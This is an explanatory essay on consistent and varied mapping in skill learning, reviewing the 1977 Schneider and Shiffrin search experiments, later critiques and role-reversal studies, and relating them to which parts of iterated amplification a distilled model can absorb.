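# Consistent and varied mapping: when practice makes a skill automatic, and which parts of deliberation can be distilled

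## Practised skills, slow deliberation and models trained on slow answers

In the psychology of skill, consistent mapping and varied mapping are two arrangements of practice. Under consistent mapping, a stimulus always calls for the same response. For example, a driver brakes at thousands of red lights, and after a few years the foot moves before the driver has thought about the light. Under varied mapping, the response to a stimulus changes from one occasion to the next. For example, a teacher might have to fetch a different child from the same crowded playground each day, so the child to look for on Monday is one to pass over on Tuesday. After a month the teacher knows every face but still has to look around for that day's child.

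The terms "consistent mapping" and "varied mapping" come from two papers on visual search that the psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977. Each person in their experiments first saw a few characters to look for, the memory set, and then watched for them in a display. A memory-set item in the display was a target, and any other item was a distractor. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), the second paper, defines consistent mapping as an arrangement in which an item that is ever a target is never a distractor. In varied mapping, items swap between the two roles from trial to trial. With practice, people's searches became fast and nearly effortless under consistent mapping but improved little under varied mapping.

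The definition of "stimulus" has to include the setting. The two psychologists point out that a red light may make a person brake when driving, and halt, walk or check the traffic when on foot. Although the light alone has several responses, it has only one when seen from the driver's seat, so the driver can practise that response without interference from the pedestrian's habits. Whether a mapping counts as consistent therefore depends partly on how much of the situation the description of the stimulus includes.

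### Automatic and controlled processing

Shiffrin and Schneider describe long-term memory as a large network of connected nodes. An automatic process is a sequence of nodes that nearly always becomes active when a particular input arrives, without the person having to control it or attend to it. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that the person has to put together with attention each time. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) gives handling a fork at dinner as an everyday example of an automatic process, and keeping a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it as an example of a controlled one.

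Psychologists usually distinguish automatic from controlled processing by several signs, including the effect of load. In search tasks, load is the number of items in the memory set multiplied by the number displayed at once.

| Mark | Automatic processing | Controlled processing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, with several processes running in parallel | Slower, and usually one step after another |
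| Load | Almost no effect | Each extra item costs time or accuracy |
| Attention | Little, unless the process itself calls for attention | Needed throughout |
| Ease of change | Hard to suppress or alter after learning | Easy to set up, change or drop |
| Practice | Gradual gains, sometimes over thousands of trials | Little needed, and performance soon levels off |

A beginning reader may need a few seconds for each letter. With practice, according to Schneider and colleagues, an expert takes in 25 letters a second and has capacity left over for the meaning. Skilled reading is also hard to switch off. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and skilled readers slow down badly when the word "red" appears in green.

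Shiffrin and Schneider argue that automatic processing depends on consistency, and not just on the amount of practice, because some learned responses do harm on the wrong trial. A habit of attending to the letter K helps when K is the target and hurts when K is a distractor, so practice that keeps switching K's role doesn't consistently reward the habit. They make an exception for learning that carries no such response. People who attend to letters go on learning to recognise them, whatever the mapping, but under varied mapping no single letter comes to stand out.

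Few real tasks are purely automatic or purely controlled. A tennis player uses controlled processing to decide to aim at the far right corner, then carries out the decision with well-practised strokes. Schneider and colleagues' working hypothesis is that essentially every task mixes the two, and that psychologists are simplifying when they call a whole task "automatic".

### What "automatic" means

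The marks in the table do not always occur together, and psychologists have argued about the label for decades. Schneider and colleagues conceded in 1982 that none of the marks is both necessary and sufficient. They proposed two rules, either of which would be enough to call a process automatic. The first covers any process that neither uses general processing capacity nor reduces the capacity available for other work. The second covers any process that takes up capacity in response to an external stimulus, however hard the person tries to ignore it. They needed the second rule because attention can itself become automatic. A well-practised target can draw a person's attention involuntarily, which disrupts whatever else the person was doing.

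In *Automaticity*, a review of the field, Moors (2016) separates four features that people conflate. A process may be uncontrolled, unconscious, efficient (needing little attention) or fast. Some theorists stress efficiency, some stress lack of control, and some require all four. Skilled typing, for example, is fast and needs little attention, yet the typist begins it on purpose and can usually stop. Moors recommends saying which feature one means whenever one calls a process automatic, which seems sensible.

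Other critics want to drop the two-way division. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and controllability cluster into two types of process, and that there are good reasons to think they do not correlate at all. They were answering Gordon Pennycook and four other defenders of dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two kinds. Pennycook's group had responded to earlier criticism by arguing that such a theory needs only one defining feature, which other features need not accompany. Melnikoff and Bargh object that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, and they quote passages in which their opponents still describe one kind of thinking as fast, effortless and autonomous. The objection is fair, but it weakens the search experiments less, because Schneider and Shiffrin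 measured the effect of load directly instead of inferring it from another feature.

Anderson (2017), in *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, questions a different claim, that automatic processing is rigid and slow to form. In one of the experiments he reviews, people saw a colour cue and then a row of letters, and had to report the middle letter only if its colour matched the cue. The cued colour changed unpredictably from trial to trial. Outer letters that agreed with the middle letter sped up the response when they were in the cued colour, but slowed it when they were in the other colour, as if people were suppressing the response that went with them. The cue had appeared only moments earlier, yet it already affected how people processed letters they had no reason to process.

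This fits poorly with the classic account, but Anderson defines automaticity more loosely. He counts a process as automatic if a stimulus triggers it regardless of the person's will, even if the process has capacity limits and the person prepared for the task deliberately. His evidence suggests that a rule can operate automatically very soon after someone adopts it, but not that long practice under varied mapping would stop load from impairing performance.

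The distinction is still in use despite these disputes. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, counts the 1977 work among four papers of the late 1970s that argued for two qualitatively different kinds of processing. He also describes the rival view that there is a single kind of processing and that some cues arrive sooner or stand out more than others.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

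Slow reasoning can also become fast, though not always. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division between a fast, intuitive "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2". On their account, slow reasoning builds up a stock of solved examples that the fast system can later use with little effort. Reading one's native language becomes fast, but complicated arithmetic stays slow for everyone except a few prodigies. The paper does not explain this difference, and it lists when a machine should hand a problem back to its fast system as an open question.

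Some AI researchers have tried to bring about this passage on purpose. The method that matters here is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed while working at OpenAI. Their starting point was a shortage of usable feedback. To train a model one has to be able to tell how well it is doing. In the game of Go the rules settle that, and for labelling pictures a person can. For setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, a single person cannot take in enough of the problem to judge the model's work. Their proposal is to let the person call on the model itself for help. The cycle goes like this:

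1. An overseer receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. The current model answers the smaller question. The overseer reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The overseer combines the partial answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that, given only the original question, it produces the combined answer directly.
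5. The improved model takes over as the overseer's helper, and the cycle repeats.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification, in which the overseer gets a better answer by splitting the question and calling the model many times on the parts. Step 4 is distillation, which means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower process produced. Christiano and colleagues write the overseer *H* and the model *X* working together as Amplify^H(*X*), and the method depends on this team being somewhat better than *X* alone. At the start, *X* answers at random, so the team is no better than the overseer alone. But the overseer can still answer some easy questions, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *X* then becomes slightly useful, which lets the overseer answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

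Suppose an overseer wants to find the largest risks in building from a hundred-page design document but cannot read all of it. The overseer might ask what the main parts of the design are, then what each part depends on, then which of those dependencies looks weakest, and weigh the answers. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, so a person does not have to take part in every question. The stages run in parallel.

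In distillation, the model is trained on questions and final answers, without the steps between them. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the tree of subquestions and that the model's own procedure will generally not resemble it. They regard this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often less efficient than treating it as a whole. The result is a fast policy (in machine learning, a rule that maps inputs to outputs) that answers from the input without redoing the deliberation.

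They tested the method on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. The models also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program acted as the overseer, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up messy real-world questions.

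### Weights and context

A neural network can draw on information in its weights and in its context. The weights are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time over many examples, and they normally stay fixed while people use the network. The context is the current input, which consists of the question, any documents or instructions, and the text the network has produced so far. That text may include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In-weights learning stores information in the weights through training, as distillation does. In-context learning is the use of information in the context without changing the weights.

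In another of the puzzles, the model receives a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. It has to work out where a given number ends up after up to 64 passes through the table. An overseer can split the work in half by asking where the number is after 32 passes, and then where *that* number goes after another 32. If the table changes, the same question, such as "where does 5 end up after 64 passes?", has a different answer, so memorised answers are useless. The method for using a table stays the same, so the model's weights could in principle hold it, but the table itself has to come from the context.

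A model's weights correspond only loosely to long-term memory, and its context only loosely to the short-term store on which Shiffrin and Schneider's controlled processes rely. A person who has practised under varied mapping can still find the target by searching, but this takes longer. A fast policy that has to answer at once cannot spend more time on a hard case, so a step it failed to absorb is more likely to cause a wrong answer than a slow one. A network can also do a fair amount of computation before it gives a direct answer, so a fast policy may still be able to produce answers that change with the context.

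The psychological result still suggests a question about distillation. If practice automates only what stays consistent, which parts of an amplified deliberation can a fast policy absorb, and which must be worked out again for each new context?

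## The 1977 search experiments

The claim that practice automates only what stays consistent comes from the first of the two 1977 papers, usually known as Part I, in which Schneider and Shiffrin reported three experiments. The first measured how often people found a target in a rapid stream of displays. The second measured how quickly they responded to a single display, and the third put two targets in the stream. Shiffrin and Schneider published Part II in the next issue of the same journal, and it opens with a summary of all three experiments.

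### One trial

Before each trial, the person studied a memory set of up to four characters. When the person started the trial, a fixation dot appeared for half a second to show where to look, and then 20 displays, called frames, followed without a break. Each frame had four positions arranged in a square, and each position held a digit, a consonant or a patch of random dots. The frame size is the number of characters in a frame. The person had to detect a target, which was a character from the memory set. Half of the trials had one target, and the other half had none.

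Every frame in a trial stayed on the screen for the same length of time, called the frame time. With a frame time of 200 milliseconds and a frame size of 2, the screen showed 40 characters in four seconds. The psychologists varied the frame time and measured people's accuracy at each setting to find how much time a given search needed.

Part II gives four successive trials under each mapping as examples. The memory set has four characters and the frame size is 2.

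| Trial | Memory set (consistent) | Distractors (consistent) | Target (consistent) | Memory set (varied) | Distractors (varied) | Target (varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 4 8 1 | K G J C M | 4 | M J D G | C F H K L | D |
| 2 | 2 5 8 3 | C H F L D | none | C J K H | L G D F M | none |
| 3 | 1 7 3 9 | K G F D M | 7 | G M C H | D L F K J | none |
| 4 | 6 5 8 2 | C M J K D | 8 | J L K F | C D G H M | L |

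Under varied mapping, D is the target on trial 1 and a distractor on the next three trials, while L is a distractor three times and then becomes the target.

The memory set changed from trial to trial under consistent mapping too, but a person who forgot it could still answer correctly, because any digit that appeared had to be the target. Under varied mapping, people had to remember the memory set to know which items were targets.

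In the consistent-mapping trials, some people searched for digits among consonants and others for consonants among digits. In the varied-mapping trials, each person's targets and distractors all came from the set that supplied only distractors in their consistent-mapping trials. Someone who searched for consonants among digits under consistent mapping therefore searched for digits among digits under varied mapping, and never had to ignore a consonant.

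### How load affected accuracy

In the first experiment, the psychologists tested 12 combinations of mapping, memory-set size and frame size, each at three frame times. Load had almost no effect on accuracy under consistent mapping but a large effect under varied mapping. Even the hardest consistent-mapping condition was easier than the easiest varied-mapping condition.

With a memory set of 4, a frame size of 2 and 120 milliseconds per frame, people under consistent mapping found about 92% of the targets and gave false alarms on about 5% of the trials without a target. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that under varied mapping with the same load, people would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame, five to seven times as long, to find about 82%.

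Schneider and Shiffrin used this contrast to explain conflicting findings about attention. Many experiments had found that people do worse when they have to take in several things at once, while others had found no decline. In an example Schneider and colleagues later gave, Eriksen and Spencer (1969) presented nine stimuli either almost simultaneously or spread over several seconds, and people did no better when they had more time for each. Schneider and colleagues point out that the studies that found no decline had all used consistent mapping. In a typical design, the target was always a T or an F and the distractors were always Ls. After enough trials, a T would draw people's attention, so it made little difference how many Ls appeared with it.

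Hearing seems to work similarly. Unpracticed listeners detect far fewer targets when they have to monitor both ears instead of one. After four to ten hours of practice with a fixed target, they do as well with both ears as with one, as long as targets do not arrive in both ears at once. Poltrock, Lansman and Hunt also ran an auditory version of the multiple-frame task and found differences between the mappings like those Schneider and Shiffrin found in vision.

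### Reaction times to a single frame

In the second experiment, people saw one frame instead of 20 and answered as quickly as they could. They made few errors, so the psychologists analysed reaction times. The useful measure is the slope, which is the extra time that each additional item adds. The steeper the slope, the more load slows people down.

Under varied mapping, reaction time rose in a straight line with both memory-set size and frame size. The slope was twice as steep when there was no target as when there was one. Under consistent mapping, memory-set size had little effect and frame size had none, and the slopes with and without a target were about equal. *Schneider and Shiffrin (1977)*, Hambrick's 1998 summary of Part I, describes the consistent-mapping slopes as close to zero.

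Fisk and Schneider later ran single-frame searches with words. In one task, people memorised up to four words and looked for any of them. In another, they memorised the names of up to four categories and looked for a word that belonged to one of them. Schneider and colleagues report the slopes in milliseconds for each extra item in memory.

| Search for | Varied, target present | Varied, target absent | Consistent, target present | Consistent, target absent |
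|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a category | 92 | 202 | 2 | 10 |
| Particular words | 47 | 68 | 19 | 19 |

Consistent mapping nearly eliminated the time that an extra category added to the search, but an extra word still added 19 milliseconds. Consistent mapping therefore doesn't guarantee a flat slope, at least not with the amount of practice these people had.

The change in slope with practice is more informative than the slope at any one time, because an easy task could have a shallow slope from the start. Kristofferson (1972) had people practice memory search for 30 days. Under varied mapping, the slope was 36.8 milliseconds per item over the first five days and 36.0 over the last five. In a separate experiment with consistent mapping, it fell from 28 to 19 milliseconds per item over 30 days. Shiffrin and Schneider found no change in the varied-mapping slope between the second and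 twentieth weeks of training.

People under varied mapping still got faster. Their reaction times fell by about the same amount at every load, so the slope of reaction time against load hardly changed. Schneider and colleagues suggest that some parts of the task stay consistent even when the targets do not, and that practice automates those parts. For example, the same button can mean "present" even when the targets change. On this reading, varied mapping blocks improvement only in the step it affects, which here is comparing the display with the items in memory.

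### Serial, self-terminating search

Schneider and Shiffrin fitted one model to the varied-mapping results of both experiments. They assumed that search is serial and self-terminating, meaning that a person compares one item at a time and stops on finding a match. The person compares the first memory-set item with each character in the frame, then switches to the next memory-set item and goes through the frame again. Each comparison and each switch takes time.

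Consider trial 4 under varied mapping. The memory set is J, L, K, F, and suppose that one frame contains L and M. The search could run as follows:

1. Compare J with L, then J with M. Neither matches.
2. Switch from J to L.
3. Compare L with L. This matches, so the search stops.

That comes to three comparisons and one switch. If the frame had held C and G instead, the person would have compared all four memory-set items with both characters, which takes eight comparisons and three switches. When a target is present, the person is equally likely to find it at any of the eight comparisons, so the search takes an average of 4.5 comparisons and 1.5 switches.

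Turning the counts into times requires a duration for each step. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) found that people compare a symbol with a memorised list at 25 to 30 items per second, or 33 to 40 milliseconds per item. If a comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a switch also takes 40 (a figure invented for illustration), a search without a target takes 440 milliseconds and an average successful search takes 240, each plus the time needed to see the frame and press a button.

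In general, let *M* be the memory-set size, *F* the frame size, *c* the time for a comparison, *s* the time for a switch and *b* the time for everything else. The average reaction times are:

- with no target: *b* + *MFc* + (*M* − 1)*s*
- with a target: *b* + ½(*MF* + 1)*c* + ½(*M* − 1)*s*

In the model, every term that grows with load is half as large when a target is present, so the predicted slope is twice as steep when there is no target, as Schneider and Shiffrin found. If people carried on through the whole list after finding a match, the two slopes would be equal. In several studies of memory search, researchers did find equal slopes and inferred that search in those tasks was exhaustive.

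The formulas also show that load is a slightly crude measure. A memory set of 4 with one displayed character has the same load as a memory set of 1 with four displayed characters. Both need four comparisons when there is no target, but the larger memory set also needs three switches. With the times above, these steps take 280 milliseconds for the larger memory set and 160 for the smaller one.

The same account explains why people miss targets in the stream. In a 200-millisecond frame, a person can compare J with both characters, switch, and compare L with both characters, which is half of the full search. If they then have to start on the next frame, they should miss about half of the targets. In the third experiment, people with this load and frame time detected about 60%. But the illustrative times also imply that 440 milliseconds would be enough to find every target, which is too optimistic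 because detecting 82% was estimated to take 600 to 800 milliseconds.

The model fits less well when the memory set contains one item. Reaction time then rose less steeply with frame size than the model implies, and Schneider and Shiffrin suggested that people may have been running a "controlled parallel search". The model also fits the word-search slopes in the table above only loosely. It predicts that the slope without a target will be twice the slope with one. The ratio is close to that for categories, at 2.2, but only about 1.4 for particular words.

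More generally, reaction times do not establish whether a search is serial. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* credits Sternberg's paper with firmly linking straight-line slopes to serial search in psychologists' minds, but warns that serial and parallel processing can look alike. If several comparisons run at once but share a limited capacity, each slows as more are added, and reaction time rises just as it would in a serial search.

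Flat slopes are also ambiguous. The Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380* describes how Moran and colleagues fitted a serial and a parallel model to several classic search tasks. The serial model did better on all of them, including the task in which the target seems to pop out and extra items add no time. Dosher, by contrast, argues in *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* that most searches, hard as well as easy, run in parallel while the eyes are still, and that hard searches fail for lack of good information. In the more recent model of Wolfe (2021), attention selects about 20 items a second, but recognising each one takes more than 150 milliseconds, so several items are processed at once and the search is partly serial and partly parallel.

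So the terms "serial" and "parallel" are the least secure part of the 1977 account, but the effect of mapping doesn't depend on them. Load still affected performance under varied mapping after weeks of practice, while it hardly affected performance under consistent mapping.

### Two targets in one stream

These results could also be explained by a single search process that runs faster under consistent mapping. The third experiment was a better test of that possibility. People watched the same kind of stream, but it now contained zero, one or two targets, and they reported how many they had seen. Two targets could appear in the same frame, in successive frames, or two or four frames apart. They could also be identical (two 7s, say) or different (a 7 and a 4).

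| | Varied mapping | Consistent mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest spacing | Targets in successive frames | Targets in the same frame |
| Easier pair | Identical targets | Different targets |

Both effects reverse between the two mappings. If consistent mapping only made a single process faster, people should have found more targets overall, but the same spacing should still have been hardest and the same pairs easiest. A difference in speed alone doesn't explain why identical targets help under one mapping and hurt under the other.

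The serial model explains at least part of the varied-mapping pattern. Someone comparing 7 with everything in the frame can find two 7s in one pass, but to find a 7 and a 4 they have to switch from one digit to the other. Targets in successive frames might be hard to detect because the person is still processing the first when the second appears. If targets attract attention by themselves, these explanations don't apply, and trouble is more likely when two targets appear at the same moment, particularly if they look the same and the person counts them as one.

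The difference in frame time doesn't seem to explain the reversal. In one pair of conditions that Shiffrin and Schneider compare, frames lasted 200 milliseconds under varied mapping and 60 under consistent mapping, so the same spacing in frames meant less time between targets under consistent mapping. But targets four frames apart under consistent mapping began 240 milliseconds apart, close to the interval that was hardest under varied mapping, and people did not find them especially difficult.

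Shiffrin and Schneider went on to use the pattern as a marker of automatic processing, but it is less reliable for that purpose. In Part II, they gave people consistent practice with two sets of easily confused consonants. Accuracy rose sharply, but two identical targets in the same frame were still easier to detect than two different ones. Shiffrin and Schneider guessed that people detected the first target automatically and then checked it with a controlled search. That explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

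### Chow's objection

Another weakness is that the two conditions differed in the categories of characters used as well as in consistency. Under consistent mapping, people looked for digits among consonants or consonants among digits, while under varied mapping, targets and distractors came from the same category. Shiffrin and Schneider acknowledged this in Part II and tried to separate the effects of category and consistency by swapping targets and distractors after long practice.

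Chow (1986), in *Automatic detection, consistent mapping, and training*, further argued that because digits and letters differ in shape, people might pick out the targets by some physical feature before attention comes into play, without any training. He also objected that frames lasted 40 to 120 milliseconds under consistent mapping but 120 to 800 under varied mapping. At the shorter times, people might have been unable to tell the patches of dots from characters. Every frame would then have seemed to hold four characters, so frame size could not have made a difference.

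Chow ran two experiments, each with 12 psychology students new to the task. Each student attended five half-hour sessions, the first for practice. On each trial the student saw one target character, then a display of one, two or four characters for 20 milliseconds, and judged whether the target was in the display. Hash signs filled the empty positions on some trials, and on others those positions were blank.

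The first experiment used digits and angular letters, such as K and X. The second used angular letters and roundish ones, such as C and Q, so that no familiar category separated targets from distractors. After a correction for guessing, accuracy changed as follows for each extra character in the display:

| | Consistent mapping | Varied mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and angular letters | −1.0 percentage points | −4.7 percentage points |
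| Roundish and angular letters | −1.6 percentage points | −4.5 percentage points |

Only the varied-mapping slopes differed reliably from zero. The students had done a few hundred trials under each mapping, whereas the 1977 participants had trained for more than ten hours. The students' "consistent" mapping also held only within a session, because the targets of one session became the distractors of another. According to Schneider and Shiffrin's theory, the students should therefore have used controlled search throughout, and extra characters should have hurt their performance under both mappings.

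The hash signs made no difference to the contrast between the mappings, so Chow's own data count against his suggestion about the patches of dots. He concluded that people were probably selecting by physical features. A teaching version of the 1977 task also suggests this. It has only 36 trials, but people find it considerably easier to spot a number among letters than a letter among other letters, according to Psychology Software Tools, which makes the experiment software E-Prime. Hambrick similarly complains that Part I does not seem to distinguish detecting simple features, which some theorists regard as innate, from detection that people have to learn.

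This is a good objection to the claim that a flat slope for digits among letters shows that training made the search automatic. The slope may have been nearly flat from the beginning. Chow also fairly complains that Schneider and Shiffrin never specified how much training automaticity requires. Without a minimum, they could attribute a steep slope to too little practice and a flat one to enough.

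Chow's results support a narrower conclusion than he suggests, however. His students looked for a single character at a time, so he never varied the size of the memory set. Schneider and Shiffrin had found that frame size mattered less than usual with a memory set of one, even under varied mapping. When Chow changed the mapping, he also changed how much the targets resembled the distractors. His results show that distinctive shapes can make a search easy without practice, but not what happens when the shapes don't help.

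Fisk and Schneider's category searches are more informative on that question. The words in a category generally have no shape in common, yet with consistent practice the time added by each extra category fell from 92 milliseconds to 2. Under varied mapping it fell by 23% early on and then stopped falling. A physical feature that people can pick out at first sight does not explain why the added time starts high and nearly disappears with practice, or why this happens only under consistent mapping.

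Chow also criticised the two-target experiment. Shiffrin and Schneider treated its spacing patterns as signs of automatic and controlled processing, but the main version used only one memory-set size and one frame size. They therefore had no measure of how load affected those searches, and inferred which process was at work from people's training. Chow calls this a confusion between a procedure and a mechanism, since an experimenter arranges consistent mapping, which may or may not produce automatic processing. He is right about the labels, but the reversed pattern still needs an explanation, and selection by physical features would be a different process from a character-by-character search.

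Chow disputed the claim that long consistent training had produced the flat slopes, but not the 1977 findings themselves or the idea of automaticity. A direct test of that claim is to keep the shapes and categories the same and change only which items are targets. If people had been relying on distinctive shapes, the swap should hurt their performance only slightly.

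## What happens when a practised mapping is reversed

In Part II, Shiffrin and Schneider twice reversed the roles of targets and distractors after practice. Suppose someone has spent weeks looking for digits among consonants and now has to look for consonants among digits. The new task is itself consistent, because every consonant is now a target and no digit is, so the only conflict is with the earlier practice.

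### Experiment 1: two halves of the alphabet

In Experiment 1, Shiffrin and Schneider removed the familiar categories by using only consonants. One set contained the nine consonants from B to L, and the other contained the nine from Q to Z. Of four people new to the task, two looked for letters from the first set among letters from the second, and two did the opposite. They watched the same kind of stream as in Part I, with four letters to look for, two letters in each frame and 200 milliseconds per frame.

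In the first 60 trials, people found 56% of the targets, about as many as people under varied mapping had found with the same load and frame time. After 1,500 trials they were finding about 90%, and false alarms had fallen from about 12% to 3%. People said they had rehearsed the memory set intently for about the first 600 trials, but later only glanced at it. Shiffrin and Schneider then shortened the frames to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials, and by the end people were finding about 82%.

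At that point the targets and distractors changed places, and the frame time went back to 200 milliseconds. Shiffrin and Schneider told participants about the change, whereas an AI system in use would have to discover a rule change made without notice. Despite the warning, participants found far fewer targets than they had as beginners. They tried various methods and eventually went back to rehearsing the memory set. They took about 2,100 trials (seven sessions) to return to 90%, a level they had first reached in about 900 (three sessions).

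Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier practice makes a new task harder than it would have been with no practice. Comparing people with their own first trials probably understates the harm, because by the time of the reversal they were used to the procedure and the fast displays. But the study had only four participants, and no comparison group switched to new letters. Each 60-trial block contained only 30 targets per person, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The slow recovery is more convincing because it lasted about 35 blocks.

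### Experiment 2: digits and letters after long practice

For Experiment 2, Shiffrin and Schneider returned to the familiar categories, digits and consonants, and used people from Part I who had done roughly 20,000 trials under the two mappings. (The description of the method implies four people, but a footnote gives three.) The targets in their consistent-mapping trials had never been distractors. The experiment swapped the two categories, so the old targets became distractors and the old distractors became targets.

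Everyone predicted that the reversal would make no difference and was startled by how hard the task became. With 60-millisecond frames, people had been detecting both targets on about 80% of the trials that contained two. After the reversal, they detected both on about 20%. If people detect each target independently, their detection rate for individual targets fell from about 89% to 45%. They barely improved over 12 blocks of 132 trials.

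Shiffrin and Schneider then doubled the frame time and ran 18 more blocks. People did better, but targets in successive frames were now the hardest to detect, as in controlled search. Automatic detection showed no clear sign of returning over all 30 blocks (nearly 4,000 trials).

Digits and letters differed just as much after the reversal as before, so that difference was not enough to produce automatic detection. This also counts against Chow's suggestion that people had picked out the targets by shape without training. Some people switched from digits to consonants and others from consonants to digits, so the fall in performance is unlikely to have happened simply because one kind of character is easier to find.

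The categories still helped after the reversal. People did better with 120-millisecond frames than they had under varied mapping with 200-millisecond frames. Shiffrin and Schneider suggest that people stopped looking for the particular characters in the memory set and looked for any digit, or any consonant. With two characters in memory and two on the screen, a full search would then take two comparisons, instead of four comparisons and a switch. Searching by category would also explain why identical pairs of targets were no easier than different pairs, although identical pairs are usually easier in controlled search. They examined category search separately in Experiment 3.

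Because of this help, and because no untrained people did the same task, Experiment 2 can't show that performance fell below a beginner's level; the evidence for that comes from Experiment 1.

The varied-mapping task changed too. Someone who had been looking for certain digits among other digits now looked for certain consonants among other consonants. This made almost no difference, although all the new characters had been consistent targets for that person. Shiffrin and Schneider infer that every character now drew attention about equally, so none had an advantage. On their account, the effect of earlier training depends on which items in the display draw attention:

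| Items that draw attention | Where this occurred | Performance compared with ordinary varied mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | Consistent mapping before the reversal | Better |
| Targets and distractors | Varied mapping in Experiment 2, after the change | About the same |
| Distractors only | Consistent mapping in Experiment 1, just after the reversal | Worse |

### Experiment 4: old targets in the wrong place

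The account depends on the claim that old targets draw attention even when people don't want them to. Shiffrin and Schneider had tested this with four people from Part I in Experiment 4, which they ran before Experiment 2. Targets appeared only at the upper left or lower right of the square display, and Shiffrin and Schneider told people to ignore the other diagonal.

Participants could ignore ordinary varied-mapping characters on the irrelevant diagonal. They did as well with four characters on the screen, two of them irrelevant, as with only two. A member of the current memory set on the irrelevant diagonal was slightly more disruptive. It lowered detection by 11 percentage points when it differed from the target and appeared one frame before it, but had no effect at the other intervals tested.

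In the most important version, people did a varied-mapping search on the relevant diagonal, while one of their old consistent targets sometimes appeared on the irrelevant diagonal, where current targets never appeared. For someone searching among consonants, the old target was a digit. It wasn't in the memory set. Each frame lasted 200 milliseconds.

| When the old target appeared | Targets detected |
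|---|---|
| Not at all | 84% |
| One frame before the target | 82% |
| In the same frame as the target | 62% |
| One frame after the target | 77% |

Shiffrin and Schneider conclude that the old target pulled attention to the wrong diagonal and that people lost time before resuming the search. The interruption was short, since a target in the next frame was hardly affected. An old target could also make it harder to detect a target in the frame before it, perhaps because people were sometimes still finishing a comparison when the next frame appeared.

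This interference differs from the Stroop effect, in which a word prompts the wrong answer. The old target had always required the same answer as the current one, that a target was present. If it had prompted that answer directly, correct detections and false alarms should both have risen. But detections fell and false alarms stayed at 4%, which suggests that the old target interfered with attention and not with the choice of response.

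People who had trained with letters noticed something similar outside the laboratory. They said their old targets seemed to "jump out" from the page as they read. One person avoided reading for an hour or more after each session.

The experiment has its own confound, though. The old target was the only digit on a screen of consonants, or the only consonant on a screen of digits, and a character unlike the others may attract attention without training. Shiffrin and Schneider did not test untrained people for comparison.

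Later experiments avoided this problem. *Automatic attraction of visual attention by supraletter features of former target strings* (2014) describes one by Kyllingsbæk and colleagues that used the letters H, N, L, T, X and Z. One letter was the target for four days. On the fifth day, a former distractor became the target, and the old target became a distractor. People were worse at telling whether the new target was present when the old one was also shown.

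The 2014 paper adds two experiments in which the stimuli were the six orders of E, L and O, so an old target had the same letters as every other stimulus. After 4,000 training trials, all five people in the first experiment did worse when the old target was present. Their average sensitivity, a measure that combines correct detections with false alarms, fell by 0.19. In the second experiment, people knew that the new target could appear only in the centre, and the old target appeared only above or below it. Average sensitivity fell by only 0.03, although it fell in seven of the eight people. This drop is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

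On the same scale, the fall from 84% to 62% in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment is about 0.7. The studies differ in their stimuli, displays and training, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Old targets seem to attract attention even when they are not the odd one out, but the effect is much smaller, especially when people know where to look. Some of the 1977 effect may have come from the contrast between digits and letters.

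Schneider and colleagues cite Moray's finding that people can detect their own name in an unattended ear, and attribute it to everyday practice in responding to it. Written names do not seem to capture attention in the same way. In an experiment by Bundesen and colleagues that the 2014 paper describes, people had to report first names in red and ignore names in white. Their own name in white interfered no more than anyone else's. A great deal of consistent experience therefore doesn't guarantee that a stimulus will capture attention, at least when it is a written word.

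### Why performance fell below the starting level

If old targets attract attention, people in Experiment 1 should have done worse after the reversal than they did as beginners. Suppose a frame contains the new target R and the old target K. With four letters in memory, a full search takes eight comparisons, and under the serial model people have time for only about half of them in 200 milliseconds. Beginners are not drawn to either letter, so they are as likely to start with R as with K. Someone trained to look for K is drawn to it first and may spend the available time comparing it with the memory set, so that the next frame arrives before they attend to R.

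Shiffrin and Schneider reject the simpler explanation that the reversal slowed every comparison, because varied-mapping search in Experiment 2 was no worse when all the characters were old targets. They are less certain why relearning took so long. People may have had to unlearn their attention to the old targets, overcome a learned tendency to ignore the old distractors, or both.

Prinz (1979), in *Locus of the effect of specific practice in continuous visual search*, attributes most of the harm from reversal to what people had learned about the old distractors. He had eight people scan lists of 512 letters for a single target, which could be any of four letters. Each person practised one search. In the test sessions they did that search, the same search with targets and distractors swapped, and two control searches with other letters. In the control searches, people were used to the procedure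 but had not practised with the letters, a comparison missing from the 1977 experiment.

| Search | Time to scan half the list | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | 28.4 seconds | 2.0% |
| Practised, with roles reversed | 40.7 seconds | 31.9% |
| Control | 39.3 seconds | 18.6% |
| Control, with roles reversed | 39.1 seconds | 20.4% |

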